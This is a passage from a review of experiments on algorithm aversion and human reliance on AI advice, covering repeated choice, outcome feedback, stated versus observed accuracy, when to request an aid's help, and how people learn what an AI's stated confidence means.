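Most importantly, people chose only once and got no further feedback after betting on themselves, so they never found out what the choice had cost them. In Study 1 it cost about 40 cents on average, which few people would have noticed anyway. The studies show how a short look at a model's record affects the decision to adopt it, but not whether the aversion would last if people kept making the choice and seeing the results.

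### Choosing again and again

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, let people make the choice 40 times. In each round, 143 students either predicted for themselves whether a share price would rise or fall, or let an algorithm predict it. A correct prediction earned 50 cents. The price depended on four published factors and a random shock:

$$\text{price} = 32A + B - 18C + 44D + \text{shock}$$

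The algorithm applied this formula with the shock set to zero, which is the best anyone can do. The factors alone always moved the price by less than €10. The shock was zero 40% of the time, and otherwise it moved the price by €10, €20 or €30 in either direction. A shock that opposed the factors, which occurred 30% of the time, therefore always reversed the price movement and made the algorithm wrong. Students knew the formula, the odds of each shock and the algorithm's 70% success rate, and had answered test questions about them. They could have applied the formula themselves, but only five did so consistently. Anyone who relied on intuition could expect to be right half the time.

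At first the students rejected the algorithm far more often than they used it:

| Rounds | Share of decisions left to the algorithm |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 25% |
| 6–10 | 42% |
| 11–15 | 46% |
| 36–40 | 51% |

Participants' reliance on the algorithm doubled, even though they kept seeing it make errors. Most of the increase came in the first ten rounds, and there was hardly any after round 20.

The feedback in this experiment was unusually helpful. After every round, students saw how much they had earned so far and how much they would have earned by always using the algorithm. A similar running total raised rule use in Davis and Kottemann's production task, but people in the 2015 studies had to work it out for themselves. The algorithm's advantage over intuition was also large. Someone who guessed every time would have about a 64% chance of being behind the algorithm after five rounds and about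 an 88% chance after 20. The students also knew from the start that the algorithm would fail three times in ten, so they had less reason to be disappointed when it did.

However, everyone received the same feedback, so the experiment can't show that the feedback caused the increase. Some students may have grown tired of guessing. After 40 rounds, the students were still making almost half of the predictions themselves, losing an expected 10 cents each time.

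Freisinger, Unfried and Schneider (2022), in *The adoption of algorithmic decision-making agents over time*, found a similar rise in a different task. They asked 474 people to predict which crowdfunding projects would reach their targets, and offered them an AI system in each of seven rounds. Groups that had learned of other people's success with the system used it more at first, while groups charged a fee used it less. These differences shrank over time as use rose. They suggest that algorithm aversion may be temporary, but here too everyone received feedback.

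Neither experiment isolates recovery from a particular failure. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) comes closer to doing so. Its 87 participants managed flood protection for a city and forecast a river's water level ten times. Each time, they made a forecast, saw advice, had a chance to revise their forecast, and then learned the true level. They lost money for every centimetre of error. Half believed the advice came from an algorithm and half believed it came from a human expert, but both groups saw the same advice. The first piece of advice was so bad that following it cost participants 30% of their starting money. All the later advice was good.

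Leffrang and colleagues did not confirm their hypothesis that the bad start would reduce people's reliance on the algorithm more than on the expert. Over the following rounds, people increased their use of the algorithm's advice more than the expert's, as the researchers had predicted. Across all ten rounds, people gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.40 and the expert's 0.31.

With about 43 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference right after the error. The screen also showed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods next to each forecast, which may have persuaded people that the first miss was unusual. Because everyone received the bad advice, nobody can tell how much of the later increase was recovery from it.

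The order of an algorithm's successes and failures may also matter. Gill and colleagues studied this with rock-paper-scissors, in which an algorithm can help by spotting patterns in an opponent's play. Participants made a provisional choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and either switched to it or kept their own. The result also showed them how the other choice would have turned out. People whose algorithm made early mistakes tended to underuse it later, while those whose algorithm started well relied on it more and more.

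People who had just accepted advice took the result into account when deciding whether to accept again, but those who had just rejected it tended to reject it again whatever the result. This may partly reflect lasting differences between people, since someone who dislikes algorithms will reject their advice round after round. But if rejecting advice itself makes people more likely to reject it again, an early failure by the algorithm could reduce their reliance on it long afterward, even when they can see how the rejected advice would have turned out, because they have stopped acting on that evidence.

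Studies outside the laboratory also suggest that results don't always change people's minds. Gill and colleagues cite research in which store managers kept their initial attitude to an algorithm even after it produced good outcomes. In another study they cite, diabetes patients relied more on algorithmic advice after their own mistakes, but not after the algorithm's. By contrast, participants in the 2015 studies still bet on themselves after seeing how badly they had forecast.

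## Outcome feedback compared with explanations and stated accuracy

An organisation that wants people to use an aid can explain how it works or state its accuracy, without showing them any results. Two teams, both using speed-dating data, compared these approaches with outcome feedback, which lets people see how the aid performed. Outcome feedback raised reliance more consistently than explanations did. A stated accuracy figure lost most of its influence once people had seen how the model did on 20 cases.

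### Predicting second dates

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2021) reports an experiment run twice, first with 800 participants from Mechanical Turk and then with 711 from Prolific, a similar site. Participants saw information on 12 couples who had met at speed dating events, including their ages, their ratings of each other and how similar their interests were. For each couple, they estimated the chance of a second date, from 0% to 100%. They then went through the same couples again with an AI model's predictions and could revise their estimates. The model's accuracy was about 79% on couples it had not been trained on.

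Some participants saw only the model's prediction. Others also saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the model's predictions across all couples (a global explanation) or its prediction for that couple (a local explanation). Three of the six groups also learned after each final prediction whether the couple had gone on a second date.

In the first version, the feedback screen also scored both the participant's and the model's predictions, which gave participants comparative feedback on each case. In the printed example, the participant had predicted a 51% chance that the couple would meet again, and the model had predicted 72%. The couple did meet again, so the participant scored 0.76 and the model 0.92. The printed example from the second version gives only the outcome.

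Ahn and colleagues use "behavioural trust" to mean weight on advice. They left out cases in which the first prediction was within 15 points of the model's, because small revisions were hard to make on the slider. The table shows each effect in standard deviations, with the published 95% interval in brackets. Each effect is calculated as the midpoint of its interval. A negative effect on error means better predictions.

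| | Weight on advice, first version | Weight on advice, second version | Error, first version | Error, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) | −0.16 (−0.27 to −0.06) | −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.06) |
| Global explanation | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) | 0.09 (−0.08 to 0.26) | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.04) | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.12) |
| Local explanation | 0.13 (−0.004 to 0.27) | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) |

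Outcome feedback raised reliance in both versions, whereas it lowered reliance in the honours task. Global explanations had a small effect in the first version, but this depended on which cases the researchers excluded. They had expected feedback to work best without an explanation, but found no sign of this. No participant reported difficulty understanding the AI, so the charts were not too confusing. The intervals for feedback and explanations overlap, especially in the second version, so the evidence that feedback raised reliance is stronger than the evidence that it raised reliance more than explanations did.

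Explanations also had little influence in two experiments. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that a model's accuracy affected reliance more than how faithfully the explanations described its reasoning. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved 24.6% of visual puzzles alone and 53.5–60.5% with an AI's answers. Adding explanations, heatmaps or the AI's probabilities did not detectably improve their results further.

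### How reliance can rise without much better decisions

Moving towards advice helps when the advice is better than the first guess and hurts when it is worse. Suppose feedback moves people's estimates 10 points closer to the model's for every couple, and this brings them closer to the truth for seven couples out of ten. Their error falls by 10 points for those seven couples and rises by 10 for the other three, so their average error falls by only 4 points.

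The same arithmetic applies to yes-or-no advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared ways of presenting and explaining advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. If *x* is the share of correct advice that people follow and *y* is the share of wrong advice that they override, then

$$\text{share correct} = 0.75x + 0.25y$$

Across the four versions, each one-point rise in the share of correct advice people followed (*x*) came with a 0.88-point fall in the share of wrong advice they rejected (*y*). People were agreeing with the AI more often almost regardless of whether it was right. Following 10 points more of the correct advice therefore raised accuracy by only about 5 points (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 8.8 = 5.3).

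Ahn and colleagues looked for a further reason in how people revised their predictions, and found that feedback made extreme reactions in both directions more common. People went beyond the model's prediction in 21.3% of cases with feedback and 8.5% without it, and moved away from the model in 6.6% of cases with feedback and 3.2% without it. People who followed the model and then found that their own first prediction would have been closer relied on the model much less for later couples, and often moved away from its advice.

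Going beyond the advice also inflates the measure of reliance. If someone gives the advice a weight of 0.5 on each of ten couples, their average is 0.5. If they instead give it a weight of 1.5 on two of those couples, the average rises to 0.7. Logg and colleagues reset values above 1 to 1, so they would have recorded 0.6.

Whether overshooting harms performance depends on the scoring method. Suppose a person first estimates a 50% chance of a second date, the model predicts 70%, and the true chance is 70%.

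| Final prediction | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (ignores the model) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% (matches the model) | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 90% (overshoots) | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The researchers paid participants according to squared error, and on that measure the overshoot cancels the whole benefit of the advice. But they mainly measured performance by absolute error, which favors extreme predictions and makes the overshoot look like the best choice. This fits their finding that average error kept falling until the weight on advice reached about 2. Mild overshooting therefore can't explain why performance improved so little on absolute error, though extreme overshooting and contradicting the model might. The overshoot also may not reflect greater trust in the model, since people who kept seeing that couples either met again or did not may have become more willing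 to make extreme predictions.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) distinguished the accuracy people are told about from the accuracy they see. In the first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether each of 40 speed daters would want to see their date again. After each prediction, they saw a model's yes-or-no answer and could change their own.

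The researchers told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy. They told the others that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large data set, and repeated the figure beside every prediction. All four figures were true. The team had built four models, tested them on 500 people, and used 40 cases on which the models gave identical answers. Everyone therefore saw the same advice, so any difference between the groups came from the stated figure.

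After 20 cases, a screen showed participants their own score and the model's, which was always 16 out of 20 (80%). They never learned the result of any single case, so they couldn't dwell on a particular mistake.

Before this screen, people who had been told the model's accuracy was 90% or 95% followed it more than people who had been told 60%, 70% or nothing. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation between people in the switch fraction before the screen and 1.4% after it. For the agreement fraction, it explained 3.6% before and 0.7% after. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference before or after the screen.

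In every group, people agreed with the model more often after the feedback screen, even when they had been told the model was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Yin and colleagues think this happened because people compared the model's score with their own, and only 68 of the 1,994 had done at least as well as the model. As evidence, they cite people who had beaten the model's stated accuracy of 60% but not the 80% they observed. The switch fraction in this group rose by 11 to 15 points, although the stated figure alone would have given them a reason to ignore the model. Because everyone saw the screen, some of the overall rise could have come from practice.

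Two further experiments varied the results people saw:

- In one, 1,042 people saw a total of 11, 16 or 20 correct answers out of 20, and then received identical advice on the next 20 cases. The better the model had done, the more often they followed it, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. The stated figure still mattered too.
- In the other, 757 people were told 60% or 90%. After a perfect 20 out of 20, those told 90% still followed the model more. After 11 out of 20, the two groups no longer differed detectably.

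One group did not fit the idea that people follow whichever did better, themselves or the model. These people had been told the model was 90% accurate, saw it get 11 right and got fewer right themselves, but did not clearly change how much they followed it. Their disappointment with the model may have offset the fact that it did better than they did.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, later also tested the effect of showing the model's confidence in each prediction. According to Ahn and colleagues, this confidence affected trust less than either stated or observed accuracy did.

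### How much 20 results can show

If an aid gets 14 of 20 cases right, the best estimate of its accuracy from those cases is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. In a yes-or-no task, the aid could be excellent or no better than a coin toss. If it gets 3,500 of 5,000 cases right, the estimate is still 70%, but the interval narrows to about 69% to 71%.

Now suppose the developer says that the aid was right in 90% of 5,000 similar cases, and a user then sees it get 14 out of 20. Pooling all the cases gives

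$$\frac{4500 + 14}{5000 + 20} = 89.9\%$$

The user should barely change their estimate of the accuracy. Even if the 90% came from only 500 cases, as in Yin and colleagues' study, the pooled accuracy would be 89.2%.

Pooling is only reasonable if the new cases resemble the old ones. A model tested in one hospital may do worse in another, and a small sample can warn of this. An aid that is truly 90% accurate gets 14 or fewer out of 20 only about 1% of the time, so a user who sees this has good reason to suspect that the stated figure doesn't apply. The results that Yin and colleagues showed people ranged from unremarkable to almost impossible. The table gives the chance of a result at least as far from the stated accuracy, in the same direction:

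| Stated accuracy | 11 out of 20 | 16 out of 20 | 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 0.006% | 13% | 12% |

People who were told the model was 90% accurate and saw it get 11 cases correct had strong reason to disregard the stated figure, and they seem to have done so. People who were told 60% and saw 20 correct had equally strong reason, but they continued to follow the model less than people who had been told 90%. The stated figures were accurate, and the researchers had chosen the cases to produce these results, but participants couldn't have known that.

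When the model got 16 of the 20 cases right, the stated accuracy should have kept much of its influence, because 20 cases don't rule out a true accuracy of 60% or 90%. Its loss of influence looks like an overreaction to a small sample, and Yin and colleagues warn that people may reject an accurate model after a poor start. But the response may also have been reasonable, because a model's exact accuracy matters less once people know that it does better than they do. Someone who gets 65% right should always follow the model, whether its accuracy is 80% or 90%.

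A small sample of an algorithm's forecasts can be misleading. In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024) told 288 Japanese students that a stock-forecasting algorithm missed by an average of either 4.9% or 18.4%, based on a large set of test data. Some students saw ten practice stocks, on which the better algorithm missed by 5.9% and the worse one by only 10.1%, so the worse algorithm looked almost twice as accurate as it was.

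### An accuracy figure needs something to compare it with

Tse and colleagues also asked whether people can make use of a stated error at all when they don't know how well they would do themselves. The students saw a year of a stock's prices, forecast the price 30 days later, then saw the algorithm's forecast and could revise their own. Some had practised first and learned only their own errors, while others also saw the algorithm's. Students who practised missed by about 8% on average, so the good algorithm was better than they were and the bad one worse. These are the average weights they gave to its advice:

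| Before the main task | Stated error 4.9% | Stated error 18.4% |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Practice, own errors shown | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Practice, both sets of errors shown | 0.48 | 0.17 |

Without practice, students moved their estimates about halfway towards those of either algorithm, although one algorithm's errors were almost four times as large as the other's. Once students had learned how large their own errors were, they could interpret the algorithms' stated accuracy, and they largely ignored the less accurate algorithm.

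The results were less consistent when students had to submit either their own forecast or the algorithm's. Even without practice, they chose the good algorithm more often than the bad one (62% and 48% of the time). Learning their own errors reduced their use of the good algorithm to 48%, though it should have shown them that the algorithm was better. Tse and colleagues suggest that students had done better than they expected. Seeing practice results that made the bad algorithm look better than it was raised its use from 20% to 28%. Students who chose it would have done better with their own forecasts. Among those who had not practised, the average error rose from 8.2% for their first forecasts to 10.3% for their final ones.

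*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of detecting deception, found that people trusted a model more when they were told its accuracy than when they were not, even if the figure was as poor as 50%. Explaining the 50% figure as a frequency removed almost all of this effect. In Yin and colleagues' study, by contrast, people told that a model was 60% or 70% accurate behaved much like people told nothing about its accuracy.

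### Choosing among AI systems

Yin et al. and Ahn et al. tested narrow models before most people had used an AI assistant, and gave each participant only one model to follow or ignore. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau et al. (2026) let participants choose among ten AI systems, some of them poor. In each of ten rounds, participants could make a decision, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or delegate it to one of the systems. Some participants saw each system's accuracy score, and others saw no information about quality.

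Showing the scores helped people avoid the poor systems and improved their results, but most of the gain was lost when poor systems were very common. It did not change how often they delegated. Without the scores, people delegated too little when few systems were poor and too much when many were, and they learned only slightly from experience. This was partly due to the design, since the result from one system revealed little about the next one a person might choose. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who saw the right answers adjusted to a single model's accuracy within a few rounds.

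Another group in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues saw both the accuracy score and a second score for the quality of the system's data, which together fully showed how good each system was. They avoided the poor systems, but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. As a result, they earned about 20% less than they could have by delegating everything.

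## Learning when to use an aid and when to ignore it

Anyone using the honours rule, the jury equation or the share-price algorithm would have done best by following it every time. Other aids are better than their users on some cases and worse on others, so users have to learn when to ask for advice. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022, and supplement) tested whether people can learn this. Participants used an aid mainly on the cases where it could help, but not nearly often enough. Regular summaries of their own accuracy had no overall effect on how often they asked for advice.

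### When the aid is worth using

In the main task, 300 dots moved across a screen. Some drifted left or right together while the rest went in other directions, and participants had to say which way the group was moving. On easy trials, 20% or 25% of the dots moved together, and the typical participant was right about 95% of the time. On hard trials, only 1% or 2% moved together, and the typical participant was right about 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The aid was right 70% of the time on both kinds of trial, and participants knew this.

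Half the trials were easy and half were hard. If people accept the aid's answer whenever they use it, the possible policies give these results:

| Policy | Easy trials correct | Hard trials correct | All trials correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the aid | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Never use it | 95% | 52% | 73.5% |
| Use it on hard trials only | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Use it on easy trials only | 70% | 52% | 61% |
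| Use it on a random half of trials | 82.5% | 61% | about 72% |

The last three policies all use the aid on half the trials, yet their accuracy ranges from 61% to 82.5%. A researcher who measured only how often people used the aid couldn't tell the best of these policies from the worst. More reliance can also lower accuracy, since someone who switches from the best policy to using the aid every time loses 12.5 percentage points.

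People watching the dots only have to notice whether they can see the movement themselves, and ask for help when they can't. They don't need to predict the aid's mistakes, unlike participants in the honours task, who couldn't tell which students the rule would misjudge.

### Advice that appeared automatically

In the first experiment, 55 psychology students classified mammograms as cancerous or normal, and another 32 judged the dots. Both groups practised on easy cases and were shown the right answers, then worked without feedback. In some blocks of trials, the aid gave advice on half the images, and its advice was always "cancer" for the mammograms and "left" for the dots. In the other blocks, it gave no advice.

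On easy cases people were right about 90% of the time, and the advice raised their accuracy by only 2 or 3 points. They evidently rejected most of the wrong advice. On hard cases the advice raised accuracy by 13 points for the mammograms and 4 for the dots. Even so, their accuracy was only 59% and 60%, and it would have been 70% if they had always accepted the advice.

The larger of these gains may have little to do with the aid. Most students called more than 70% of the hard mammograms cancerous in the blocks without advice, perhaps because missing a cancer seems worse than raising a false alarm. Half the images in those blocks showed cancer, compared with 70% of the images that came with advice. Someone who ignored the advice and called three-quarters of the hard images cancerous at random would be right 50% of the time in the blocks without advice and 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25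 × 0.3) on the images with it. The dots are better evidence because people didn't favor one answer, and Liang and colleagues used only dots after that.

### Asking for advice

In the second experiment, 162 students could request advice on any trial by pressing a key and waiting one second. The aid could now point either way. Half the students practised only on easy trials, while the other half also practised on 80 hard ones and then saw their score. During the 480 test trials, half of each group received a summary after every 80 trials. This was own-accuracy feedback, given as a total. It showed students their accuracy on easy and hard trials separately, how many times they had requested advice, and their results in earlier blocks, but not the aid's score.

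Students asked for advice far more often on hard trials than on easy ones. Those who had practised on hard trials asked for it on 40% of hard trials, compared with 30% for those who had not, and both groups asked for it on 8% of easy trials. The hard practice therefore raised reliance only where it was useful. It did not make students noticeably better at seeing the movement. They averaged just 53% during the practice, and only one of them did as well as the aid, so they had probably learned that they needed help.

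The summaries had no overall effect (p = .62). The published figures suggest that they could not have raised requests by more than about 5 percentage points on average. Their effect did depend on the practice, however (p = .016):

| | Requests without summaries | Requests with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Practised on easy trials only | 24% | 15% |
| Practised on easy and hard trials | 21% | 27% |

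The fall in the top row was significant (p = .03), but the rise in the bottom row was not significant by itself. Liang and colleagues tentatively suggest that students who were new to the hard trials used the summaries to follow their own progress instead of comparing themselves with the aid. Improving from 52% to 56% might encourage someone to keep practising, although both scores are well below 70%.

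On hard trials, students were right 67% of the time with advice and 59% without it. The 59% is higher than their score in practice, perhaps because they had improved or because they asked for advice on the trials where they saw least. On easy trials, they were right 83% of the time with advice and 95% without it.

### Too few requests or the wrong cases

A person can lose accuracy by using an aid too often or too rarely, or by using it on the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates these two kinds of loss. It first compares the best possible accuracy, 82.5% for the dots, with the better of always or never following the aid, 73.5%. Choosing well when to use the aid can therefore add up to 9 percentage points. It then calculates the accuracy a person would have reached by using the aid as often as they did, but on the best cases. The gap between that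 accuracy and 82.5% is the reliance loss, and the gap between it and the person's actual accuracy is the discrimination loss.

The framework counts only cases where the person and the aid disagree, but requests for advice can illustrate the idea. Students who had practised on hard trials requested advice on 40% of hard trials and 8% of easy ones, or 24% overall. With the accuracies in the first table, they would be right 76.1% of the time. If they had made the same number of requests but only on hard trials, they would have requested advice on 48% of those trials and been right 77.8% of the time. Because they mostly asked on the right trials, they would lose only 1.7 points by asking on the wrong ones, compared with 4.7 points by asking too seldom.

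### An explicit hint

The third experiment was designed to persuade people to use the aid on every hard trial. All 65 students practised on both kinds of trial, and every summary now included the aid's score, which made it comparative feedback. About half the students also received a hint that nobody in an earlier experiment had got more than 65% of the hard trials right, and that using the aid selectively on them could give 70%. After each block these students also learned how much better or worse they would have done on the hard trials by always using the aid.

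The researchers also changed the payments. Students earned $2 if they averaged at least 80% on easy trials, which they couldn't do by following the aid blindly, and another $3 if they scored above 65% on hard trials in at least two of the six blocks.

| | No hint | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Requested advice on hard trials | 47% | 56% |
| Requested advice on easy trials | 11% | 17% |
| Correct on hard trials | 63% | 65% |
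| Correct on easy trials | 95% | 92% |

None of the differences between the two groups was significant. But with so few students, the 95% interval for the effect on all requests runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 19, so the hint may have had an effect. Twenty-five students in each group earned the larger bonus. Students with the hint passed the 65% mark in more blocks (4.2 compared with 3.3, p = .006), but this comparison seems to include only those who earned the bonus, and the researchers treat it with caution.

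A student who used the aid on every hard trial would pass the mark in about 70% of the six blocks and would be almost certain to get the two passes needed for the bonus, but 15 of the 65 students missed the bonus. Once students had passed twice, they had no further financial reason to use the aid.

Requests on hard trials rose over the six blocks in both groups and were higher than in the second experiment, where they averaged 40% at most. Requests on easy trials stayed level. Including the aid's score in the summaries may have increased requests on hard trials, but so could the new payments, and there was no comparison group without the score.

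### Why people didn't ask more often

Overconfidence is unlikely to explain why students made most of the judgements themselves, since they knew that the task was hard. After practising on hard trials, and before seeing their score, 147 students estimated how many of the next 100 trials they would get right, and most of them (102) guessed too low.

Some students said they wanted to compete with the aid or saw it as a crutch. Others may have hoped to improve with practice. Asking for advice also took time, and doing so on all 240 hard trials would have added four minutes. But people don't seem to have weighed the benefits of advice against its drawbacks very carefully. In a small pilot, each request cost 70% of what a correct answer earned. Advice that raises the chance of being right from 50% to 70% is worth at most 20% of what a correct answer earned, yet 37 of the 44 participants bought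 some.

Students who saw the aid make more errors did not clearly use it less later, either. Liang and colleagues looked at 73 students who had requested advice on an easy trial early in the test, where they could tell whether the advice was wrong, and compared how often they used the aid on later hard trials. This is a weak test because each student had seen only a few pieces of advice. But these students, like those with the share-price algorithm, had known the aid's failure rate from the start.

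A larger experiment also found no clear evidence that errors on easy tasks discourage people from using a tool more than errors on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed once, three times or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .16).

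Participants changed their bids surprisingly little in response to the number of errors. If they had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, one error in ten would have justified a bid of 45 cents, and five in ten a bid of 25 cents. They may have expected it to succeed less often because they had to write its instructions themselves.

### An aid that is worse than the person

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) reports an experiment in which people had to learn whether to use an aid at all. Eighty students judged whether products were faulty from the length of a bar on a screen, first alone and then with an aid. The aid was right 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the other half. Alone, the students were right about 81% of the time, assuming they were equally ready to give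 either answer. During practice, everyone received feedback on whether they were right, and half continued to receive it afterwards.

The continued feedback made students follow the advice more on average, and the researchers found no sign that this effect depended on which aid they had. With the better aid, students were right about 84% of the time without the feedback and 89% with it. With the worse aid, they were right about 79% of the time either way, slightly less than when they worked alone, so the feedback did not teach them to ignore it.

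The worse aid may still have been useful, although Wiczorek and Meyer argue that people should have ignored it completely. If its errors were unrelated to the students' own, the students could have used it to settle close cases and relied on their own judgement when a bar was clearly long or short. By a standard calculation for such tasks, this would have raised their accuracy from 81% to about 84%. But they would have gained nothing unless they knew which of their judgements were unreliable.

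*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people rely on algorithms too much when their own insights are more valuable and too little when those insights are less valuable.

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

An aid can also help users decide when to rely on it by reporting its confidence in each answer. This works only if users know how the reported confidence relates to the aid's accuracy, and many AI systems are overconfident.

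In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants saw a brief animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right, then learned whether their judgment was correct. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so only the AI's confidence could help participants judge its answer. The AI was right half the time.

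The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the AI. The table shows each version's typical confidence and participants' accuracy in the first and last ten trials.

| Version | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
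| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for the AI's overconfidence or underconfidence well enough to end up as accurate as people with the standard version. At first, people with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end, they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones.

The reversed version was much harder. Participants started below chance because they took high confidence as a good sign. By the end, they accepted 73% of the aid's right answers and 35% of its wrong ones. But over the last 20 trials, 44% of them were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. The true share who failed to learn may be closer to half, because a person who guesses has a 13% chance of scoring above 60% over 20 trials.

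### How people adjust

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people convert the AI's stated confidence *c* into their own estimate *v* of the chance that it is right:

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here *b* is general trust in the AI and *w* is sensitivity to its confidence. If *b* is 0 and *w* is 1, the person takes the stated confidence at face value. If *w* is negative, higher confidence makes the person trust the answer less. After each trial, both numbers change in proportion to the person's error, which is 1 − *v* if the AI was right and −*v* if it was wrong. The change in *w* is larger when the stated confidence is further from 50%.

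In the model, the average participant starts at about *b* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.69, and so thinks an answer with 90% confidence has an 89% chance of being right. If that answer is wrong, *b* falls to 0.19 and *w* to 0.59 under the learning rates estimated for the overconfident version. The participant then thinks the next answer with 90% confidence has an 82% chance of being right. Their estimate for answers with 50% confidence also falls, from 65% to 55%.

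At the start, the average participant would have expected the AI to be right whenever its confidence was above about 30%. By the last trial, this cut-off was an estimated 66% for people with the overconfident version and 29% for people with the underconfident one. The best cut-offs were about 73% and 27%, respectively.

In the reversed group, sensitivity fell to −2.15 among those who learned, so they had come to treat high confidence as a bad sign. Among those who did not learn, it ended near zero. They had apparently stopped treating high confidence as a good sign without discovering that it was a bad one, although Li and Steyvers describe them as resistant to changing their first impression.

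The improvement in the reversed group almost certainly came from the feedback, since nothing else in the task revealed what the signal meant. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The AI's confidence was so informative that an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time, and the results came immediately. Participants also had no judgement of their own to rely on.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to identify cities from photographs, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average confidence was 60% (too low), 70% (accurate) or 80% (too high). In the first experiment, 126 people took part without feedback. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one noticed that its confidence was off. The advice raised accuracy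 by 11.9 points when the AI's confidence was accurate, but by only 6.5 points when it was too low and 7.2 points when it was too high.

In a second experiment, another 126 people received feedback on every practice trial and a summary of the AI's performance. The researchers also told them whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and about three-quarters then described its confidence correctly. Participants using the overconfident AI accepted bad advice less often, but they also lost trust in its answers and rejected good advice more often, so their results did not improve significantly. Many seem to have relied on their own judgement instead of correcting for the error in the AI's stated confidence.

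### Reacting to the latest result

People have trouble learning an aid's overall accuracy, and learning a separate accuracy for each kind of case is harder. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid was right and estimated the chance that it would be right about the next one. In most groups, the aid's accuracy changed without warning, for example from 95% to 55%. The students' estimates moved towards the true accuracy but lagged behind it, and the latest result had a large effect on them.

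The model that fitted best assumes that people keep two running estimates, each updated by the same rule:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + \text{rate} \times (\text{result} - \text{old estimate})$$

People keep two estimates of how often the aid is right. After each use, both estimates move toward the result, which is 100% if the aid was right and 0% if it was wrong. One moves a small fraction of the distance and the other a larger fraction. People normally rely on the slow estimate, but switch to the fast one when the two are far apart. In one group, the fractions averaged 0.03 and 0.35, and people switched when the gap reached 31 points. Suppose both estimates start at 75%. One error lowers the slow estimate to 73% and the fast one to 49%, so the person still reports 73%. A second error lowers them to 71% and 32%, a gap of 39 points, and the person's report suddenly drops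 to 32%. An aid that is right 75% of the time makes two errors in a row quite often, so someone who learns this way will sometimes give up on it for no good reason.

Not everyone learned like this. Among students whose estimates clearly fitted one model best, the share who fitted a model with no learning ranged from 7% to 47% across groups. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) also reports that people's trust in an automated aid did not follow changes in its reliability, even though they received immediate feedback.

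*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found even less change across 7,200 decisions by 240 people, who used AI advice on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After learning whether the AI had been right, people left their estimate of its future accuracy unchanged 67% of the time. They may not have bothered to enter some small shifts, so this figure probably overstates how often they learned nothing. People were more likely to change their estimate when the result was further from what they had expected. When they did change it, the size of the change was close to a statistical benchmark.

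## Language-model advice with and without the right answers

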